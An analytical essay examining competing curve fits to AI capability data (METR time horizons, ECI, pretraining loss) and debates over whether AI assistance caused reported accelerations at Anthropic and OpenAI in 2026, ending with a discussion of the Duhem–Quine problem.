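A rough reconstruction shows how the fit arrived at this answer. With a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early growth rate of 0.85 percent a day, the curve puts GPT-5 at 132 minutes (METR measured 138) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 169 minutes (METR measured 173). But it puts GPT-4 at about 12 seconds, and METR measured 5.4 minutes. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimized squared errors in minutes, so missing GPT-4 by five minutes matters very little, even though the prediction is too low by a factor of 26. METR's method minimizes errors in the logarithm and would have penalized the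 same miss heavily. Neither standard is wrong in itself, but measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, and almost any curve looks nearly straight over a few months.

Later models scored above the ceiling of 210 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025 and the paper left out, scored 289 minutes, but its interval ran from 110 to 1,268, so it couldn't refute the ceiling by itself. Opus 4.6 could, because the bottom of its interval was 318 minutes. However, METR had switched to the new tasks by then, which gave some recent models higher scores. If we raise the ceiling by 55 percent, as much as GPT-5 gained, it becomes about 325 minutes. That is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6 but less than half of the central estimate.

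A simpler test is to check for doublings after the supposed inflection point, because a logistic curve is already halfway to its ceiling there and can never double again. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it had grown at that rate since June 2025, it would have doubled almost five times.

These results count against this particular logistic curve, but not against a ceiling in general. A logistic curve with a ceiling of several thousand hours would still be close to exponential today. The extrapolated exponential also did badly. According to Cotra, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January she guessed 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance of no more than about 40. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

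### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues put more theoretical weight on another model, which deserves separate treatment because it makes a different prediction. It splits a model's horizon into a base ability and a contribution from reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow their own logistic curve. The base part's inflection point is November 21, 2024, soon after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and the reasoning part's is June 6, 2026. On this account, improvements to the base models were running out when reasoning arrived and kept the overall trend going.

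The model's underlying idea is good. When several technologies multiply together and each follows its own S-shaped curve, their product can look exponential for a long time. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this. In their simplified case, every component grows at the same rate until it matures. With three components, the overall growth rate starts at three times the rate of a single component, then falls to two times, one times and finally zero as each component matures.

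But in the simplified case growth can only slow down, because all the components are present from the beginning. METR's doubling time has shortened, which requires a new component to arrive partway through, as reasoning did. The forecast therefore depends on whether something else as important as reasoning comes along. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine this from the data, and they leave the question to people who know the field.

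Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence against the two-part model than against the single curve, because it came out four months before the predicted inflection in reasoning. The two-part model follows METR's old trend until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at seven months per doubling, that trend reaches about six hours in July, a level Opus 4.6 had probably passed in February. So both the two-part model and the exponential it competed with were too low.

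Its central claim, the slowdown after June 2026, is harder to check. By then the base part is near its ceiling and the reasoning part is halfway to its own, so the horizon can at most roughly double after that. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would almost triple between early June and late November. METR's tasks measure the best models too poorly for that difference to settle the matter, and a trend fitted over two years would barely change if growth slowed in the last few months.

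Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also list most of the weaknesses themselves: they tested their models on the same data they used to fit them, some of the models have more adjustable settings than METR's, and comparing errors between curves fitted by different standards isn't fair. They haven't shown that base ability and reasoning multiply. They did show that in February 2026 a competent analyst could use METR's data to argue for a plateau. Within weeks, new data had made the most definite version of that argument untenable.

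### Eight curves on four measures

People had been drawing opposite conclusions from these scores for some time. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Three shrinking numbers in a row look like superexponential growth. But when tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's scores, one commenter considered them strong evidence *against* the superexponential forecast in *AI 2027*. At 80 percent success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and the forecast's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. (That was apparently the graph in which the forecasters later found an error.)

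It is fairer to choose between curves by how well each predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves this way. In the formulas, *y* is a capability score, *t* is time, and the other letters are parameters to be fitted.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies for the future |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
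| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | *a*₁ + *b*₁*t* and *a*₂ + *b*₂*t* | A new constant pace |
| Line with at most one bend | Slope changes at one date | A new constant pace |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Acceleration |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Strong acceleration |
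| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite score at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI applied them to the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon in hours is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means it is growing far faster than exponentially.

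The test reproduces the forecasts someone could have made at successive dates. For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fits all eight curves to the models released up to January 2024 and checks their predictions against later models. It then adds one model at a time, repeating the fit and the check after each. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Its conclusions held under all four ways it prepared the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies.

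Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. The single straight line did worse on all three measures, which is strong evidence that progress sped up.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why it showed no acceleration. Or an acceleration may have occurred but not be detectable, because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration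 may not extend to work that is harder to check.

The test couldn't identify a single law of growth. Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, to see whether another curve would rank first. On each individual measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the separate lines. Separate lines mean that progress sped up once and then held steady at the faster pace, which people on the gradual side can easily accept, whereas a hyperbolic curve means that the pace keeps rising, as people on the abrupt side expect.

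The six-month window partly explains the tie. In the earlier example, exponential and superexponential paths that started together were only 3 percent apart after six months. A longer window would separate the curves better, but it would leave fewer predictions to check, and reasoning models had existed for only about a year and a half.

The winning curve would not have helped a forecaster in early 2024 predict the acceleration, because it gives reasoning models a separate line and there weren't any yet. Also, none of the eight curves has a ceiling. The separate lines and the line with a bend could have shown a slowdown, but the other six allow only a constant or rising pace. This was a sensible choice for Epoch AI, which was asking whether progress had accelerated, but it means the result contradicts Ge and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Acceleration up to April 2026 is compatible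 with a later plateau, and their two-part model includes both.

### Is every doubling the same size?

The vertical axis of METR's chart shows a doubling of the time horizon from 4 minutes to 8 and a later doubling from 4 hours to 8 as equal steps, but the AI may have improved by very different amounts. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined this possibility using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

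METR's equation assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(task length) with a flexible curve *f* that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, as long as it never falls:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β × *f*(log₂(task length))

Here α is the AI's ability, and *f* converts the time a human needs for a task into the task's difficulty. The shape of *f* is estimated from the data. On held-out groups of tasks, the resulting model predicted success better than the best version of METR's method by all 12 accuracy measures used.

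The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

This can make the horizon's growth speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit every six months. Each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except in the flat stretch, where going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only one unit in total. The horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, grows fifteenfold in the next six months, and then returns to its earlier pace. Someone who saw only the horizons would conclude that progress had sped up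 sharply and then slowed, even though the AI had improved steadily.

This may explain some of the acceleration on METR's chart. On the January tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the best models spent most of that time in the flat stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes about nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. The flat stretch can't explain that growth, because difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time in this range. The pace of 2025 therefore looks real, at least for tasks of this kind.

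Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, and one of their results supports the straight line on METR's chart. They plotted each AI's ability, α, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general skill at its tasks than of the task length an AI can handle.

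The larger worry is about tasks that METR doesn't have yet. Its longest ones take about 30 hours, and the relation between human time and difficulty could change again beyond that. Cotra expects it might flatten because teams routinely split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks, whereas nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people. If long projects consist mostly of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work, with other AIs to manage it, might be able to do projects of any length. The horizon would then grow toward infinity, as on a hyperbolic curve, without any sudden gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since breaking a six-month project into separable pieces might itself take two months. If *f* instead becomes steeper because long tasks require judgment that short ones don't, the same steady gains in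 ability would look like a logistic curve approaching its ceiling.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, we need a scale on which every step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. AI capability has no such scale, so we can stretch or compress the axis until a curve has nearly any rising shape we like. For example, taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, and we have no measurement to determine which of the two is the true shape of "capability".

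Lewis's argument is strong against claims about capability in general, but it doesn't undermine narrower ones. Stretching the axis doesn't change whether one AI is better than another on a set of tasks, or the date on which an AI first solves half of the 12-hour tasks. A forecast that the horizon on a fixed set of tasks will pass 200 hours by a certain month remains just as testable. Forecasters can even bet on the shape of the curve if they specify the tasks, but they can't infer a bend in AI progress as a whole from a bend in that curve. Naam found that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR-based projections, which illustrates that another set of tasks can give a different curve for the same models.

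### The same curve from different causes

Even if we solved all these problems and knew the exact curve, different processes could have produced it. The pace of progress is roughly the amount of research effort multiplied by the progress each unit of effort brings. If the pace doubles, AI may have doubled the effort, or researchers may have found a better training method that made the same effort twice as productive.

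Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress getting easier, and he cites reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, as an example. The cause affects what to expect next, because extra effort from AI can grow as AI improves, while the gains from a better training method may run out in a year or two. Arguments about the faster trends of late 2025 and 2026 center on this question of cause.

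Investors could produce a superexponential curve for a while by raising research budgets faster every year, even if AI were not improving itself. AI's contribution to research can also grow without changing an exponential trend. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so human researchers on their own would make only 80 percent as much progress each year as the year before, while AI multiplies their output by another 1.25 every year. The two effects cancel exactly. After three years, people alone would work at about half their original pace, AI would nearly double what they achieve, and the chart would still show a straight line.

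## Disputes over what causes an acceleration

In November 2026, METR reported two breaks in trend less than three weeks apart. The first was in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, and the second was in how well OpenAI's models predict text. If AI's help with research caused these breaks, they are early signs of the feedback loop that the abrupt view depends on. If they happened because the companies found a better training method or finished delayed work, someone who expects gradual progress can accept that both breaks are real and change their view very little.

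### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

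That interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the problem Lewis raised about stretching the axis.

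When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026. That implies that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 15 percent faster than before the break (2^0.2 is 1.15). But for late 2025, METR thinks other factors probably played a large role. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

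The interviewees gave different explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found a staff survey of little use, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

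An outside estimate from earlier in the year supports the idea that AI wasn't the main cause at first. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the spring. If engineering is half of research and the other half goes no faster, Amdahl's law gives overall speed-ups of 1.17 and 1.23. To reach the 1.7 that METR's guess implies for October, the engineering speed-up would have to be almost 6, or AI would have to speed up the other half as well.

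Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents alone must have at least doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### What the redactions leave

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In one published interview quote, the researcher's preferred explanation for the speed-up is a "non-AI factor" whose name Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

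The public has METR's verdict, which we can treat as an observation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR's team would credit AI with most of the speed-up 70 percent of the time if AI had caused most of it, and 25 percent of the time if it had not. A verdict crediting AI would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in favor of AI as the main cause, which is useful but far from decisive.

There are reasons to trust METR here. It took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. However, METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

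METR and Anthropic had already described the same data differently. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, as Brinsa notes. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, but the errors were too large to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

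### Reasoning training, a year late

The best-known rival explanation for an acceleration doesn't involve any help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) proposed it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024 and continued after METR's assessment. It starts from the acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. When nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company, only OpenAI's trend had accelerated. Its slope roughly doubled and then stayed about constant, while Anthropic's didn't change.

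Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole didn't double its pace twice. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough to help much. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

This explanation has the advantage of relying on a cause that we know can double a company's pace. It also explains why the ECI shows no sign of a second break at OpenAI in early 2026, which METR's attribution doesn't. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, we might expect OpenAI to show a second break.

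But the two accounts overlap, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Reasoning training may have caused most of the acceleration at first, and AI most of it a year later. The slope could then have stayed at twice its old value throughout, and a chart of scores would not show the change in cause. Testing this requires evidence other than scores.

### Other lines through the same points

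Another LessWrong writer, dprkay (2026), drew different trend lines through METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a class above its Opus line. If the new class brought a one-time jump, a fitted line that doesn't allow for one will exaggerate the change in slope.

| Reading of the scores | New slope divided by old slope |
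|---|---|
| One bend in October 2025 (METR's main analysis) | 1.9 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| Jump, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Jump only, using public models | about 1 |

Mowshowitz thinks the last reading is valid if one looks only at public models, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models refute it. METR likewise found that these models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. Outsiders without access to them could still have believed that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

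The remaining readings give similar forecasts. At METR's slope, AECI rises about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before the break. At 1.63 times the old slope, it would rise about 25 points a year, so after one year the two forecasts differ by about three months of progress at the old rate. Yet they imply different causes, because a jump that comes from a larger class of model won't repeat every year.

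A jump is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about training compute, as dprkay recognizes. Mythos Preview may have been on the long-run trend for training compute, while some of the smaller Opus models were below it. Or METR may have meant only that training compute wasn't growing faster than before.

After trying these lines, dprkay suspects that METR is right about the current pace but that progress was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. This reading would favor the abrupt view more than METR's single bend does, because a pace that goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2 looks more like a feedback loop, while one that goes from 1 to 2 and stays there would suggest a better training method. dprkay also allows that the pattern could be noise, or that benchmarks could make progress look like a straight line because people design new ones in response to the latest models.

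### OpenAI's falling loss

The second break is in a quantity that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Before a language model learns to reason or follow instructions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is its average surprise at what comes next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

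where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct one. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

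METR pointed out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. These laws have the form

loss = *L* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute, *L* is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the gap above the floor. If the gap is 0.25 and that fraction is 20 percent, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05, the second by 0.04 and the third by 0.032. Steady growth in compute therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. A sharp acceleration requires much faster growth in compute, better methods or data, or an error in the measurement.

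Measurement error could explain some of the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and also reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would make the early progress look too small. This couldn't create a break in 2026, but it could exaggerate the ratio between the two slopes.

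In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation that doesn't involve AI. It is widely believed that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then scaled up in several steps using compute it already had. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for such a run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

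*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.143 in two and a half years, or about 0.057 a year. If steady research merely reached the models late, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's slopes, and the loss should fall by roughly 0.06 a year once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is driving the improvement, the loss should keep falling by 0.16 a year or more.

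### Anthropic's curve as a comparison

Data from a second company, Anthropic, help here because no one has reported a comparable two-year delay there. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's losses on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to agree on limits to the pace of AI.

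Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three successive Sonnet models, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 that November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, until November. However, this calculation uses only the first and last models in each period and compares models of different sizes.

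Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's loss had fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

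The data seem to best fit a modest speed-up at both OpenAI and Anthropic, plus a backlog at OpenAI. The backlog alone would give us no reason to expect an acceleration at Anthropic, and if AI's help were the only cause, we would expect the breaks in trend at the two companies to be more similar. But the shared speed-up need not come from AI, since both companies could have found similar improvements in their data or methods.

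Anthropic's curve is also evidence that nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't fully account for 2026. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning, which is how companies train models to reason, greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and the unreleased model in November, AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225. Reasoning training can't explain the fall in loss, so something else must have improved. Reasoning training could still explain much of the break in late 2025, which METR also suspects had causes other than AI.

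### Why capability scores show no matching break

OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in early 2026, but the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. Roughly the reverse happened in 2024, when OpenAI's scores began to rise faster while its loss hardly moved. The figures reported by 机器之心 show how weakly loss and capability scores can be related.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
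| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

On December 5, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a research note. They think models differ both in loss and in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason before they answer. Both capability indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's progress may have come from better use of output tokens in some periods and from better pretraining in others.

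For example, suppose OpenAI's models gain 23 points on an index in each of two years. In the first year, 20 points come from better use of output tokens and 3 from pretraining. In the second, 2 come from better use of output tokens and 21 from pretraining. The index rises at the same rate in both years, although the contribution of pretraining has grown sevenfold.

METR presents this only as a possible explanation, and it is flexible enough to fit many patterns after the fact. One could test it by running old and new models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on how much they may write. If Kinniment and her colleagues are right, the scores should show a break in early 2026, since the models could no longer benefit from long reasoning. If there is still no break, lower loss may not improve performance much on these tasks.

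Until someone does this, the sevenfold figure is poor evidence for the abrupt view. The improvement in pretraining may eventually speed up capability gains, as Pachocki expects, but it hasn't yet made the capability indices rise faster.

### Davidson's three stages

Even people who accept that AI is causing most of the acceleration can disagree about what follows. Tom Davidson, whose models were discussed earlier, separates two conclusions that people tend to draw together from METR's assessment: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In November 2026, Davidson found strong evidence for the first and only moderate evidence for the second.

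He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. A higher ECI score gives a company more AI research labor, adjusted for quality.
2. More labor gives it more total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More effort raises the ECI score further.

Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe. Anthropic's models gained about two years of ordinary progress on the index, and this apparently added far more labor than he would have expected.

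Davidson changed his mind only a little about the second stage. In the November 12 version of his post, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views. In the November 18 version, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of these views, since computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

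The third stage looks slightly stronger to him, because some of the recent progress came from research getting easier, not from more effort.

The two conclusions need separate evidence because they depend on different quantities. The date of full automation depends on how much further AI has to improve and how fast it is improving, regardless of what caused any acceleration. Suppose full automation is 40 AECI points away. It would take about two years and eight months at 15 points a year, but less than a year and a half at 29 points a year.

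Progress afterwards depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if each point on the index adds at least 15 percent to research effort. Suppose each point adds 20 percent to research labor. If total effort rises 0.9 percent for every 1 percent of extra labor, a point adds about 18 percent to effort and progress accelerates. If effort rises only 0.5 percent, a point adds about 10 percent and progress slows. Full automation can arrive on the same date in both cases.

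Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up may still have to accept the second conclusion. Davidson argues that because progress has become faster, at least one stage must be stronger than people thought. If AI added little labor, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress, which makes the third stage stronger. In his revised version, he made an exception for cases where other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also sped up significantly.

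His argument is correct about the past year but weaker as a guide to the future. If reasoning training made progress easier only temporarily, research will get harder again, perhaps just when AI takes it over. The third stage stays strong only if researchers keep finding improvements of similar size. Davidson himself calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

### Data that would separate the causes

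Most of the necessary data already exist inside the companies. A simple way to organize them is to treat the change in pace as a product:

new pace / old pace = effect of extra staff and experiments × effect of AI's help × change in progress per unit of effort

If the pace has doubled, and records show that extra hiring and experiments alone would have raised it 1.2-fold, then AI's help and easier research must together account for a factor of about 1.67. If a trial shows that AI's help contributes a factor of 1.3, easier research accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.28. Without such measurements, people can divide the doubling among the three causes to suit their views.

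The records of staff and computing power have to go back several years, because steady growth can't explain a break in the trend. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If it was growing as fast before October 2025, hiring helped sustain the earlier trend but doesn't explain the acceleration.

Companies would also have to report how much computing power they devote to each use. McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. This supports METR's finding that bigger training runs didn't cause the acceleration. But Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Faster growth in experiments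 could have sped up progress without making any single training run larger.

Spending on AI should be tracked separately from research speed. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that the heaviest-using tenth of the company's researchers each used at least $7,500 of AI per day by mid-August, about double the figure five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that is nearly $1.9 million each at list prices, though the actual cost is perhaps a tenth of that. If researchers are faster mainly because they use more AI, the gains will slow when spending growth slows, but they can continue if the same spending is buying better help.

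Records of staff time would show how researchers use the hours they save. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the rest of the day waiting for a training run or planning better experiments. The effects on progress would be very different, but the researcher could report the same personal speedup in a poll either way.

Only a trial can measure AI's contribution directly, but people now resist working without AI, as METR found with software developers. They also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a useful measure. A company could instead give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, and compare how much each group improves the same training process with the same computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed keeping new frontier models out of capabilities research for some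 days after training, to leave time for safety tests. That would be too short for this trial, since dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up. Teams with the new model would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, or the other teams would benefit from the model too.

Comparisons between companies take less effort. If AI is the cause, companies with similarly capable internal models should speed up at about the same time, and again with each better generation. If a training method is the cause, each company should speed up once, when it adopts the method. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their losses, and a curve from Google would add a third case. Both companies have also agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own staff, so the evaluators could check the full breakdown even if the companies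 keep it secret.

Analysts will also need to know when a company slows down on purpose. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If a company makes no progress for six weeks of a year and otherwise moves at twice its old pace, its average for the year will be about 1.8 times the old pace. Someone who doesn't know about the delay could mistake the shortfall for the effect of a bottleneck.

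## How each side fits unwelcome data into its view

If Anthropic's models improve more slowly in 2027 than the abrupt view predicts, supporters of that view could blame the six-week delay. If the models improve faster than expected, supporters of the gradual view could answer that they never disputed fast progress on benchmarks. Either reply might be right. A forecast depends on both the view behind it and side assumptions, such as that companies will train new models on schedule and that the tests measure what matters. A failed forecast shows that the view or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which.

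Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge and concluded that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. An auxiliary hypothesis is a side assumption that people can revise to protect a theory.

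In the 1840s Uranus was drifting off the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, and in 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning, proposing that there was unseen matter close to the Sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

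In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such revisions. He described a research program as a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when predictions fail. He called a program progressive if the revisions produce new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate what has already happened. But he accepted that a degenerating program can recover, so his standard doesn't determine when to abandon one, which limits its use in a dispute about the next few years.

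### How much blame a theory deserves

Probabilities allow a more exact answer. Let *h* be the theory and *a* the side assumption, and suppose that together they rule out what happened. The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out in 2001 what follows if the failure matters only because it rules out this combination. If *h* and *a* are independent,

P(*h* | failure) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a*)] / [1 − P(*h*) × P(*a*)]

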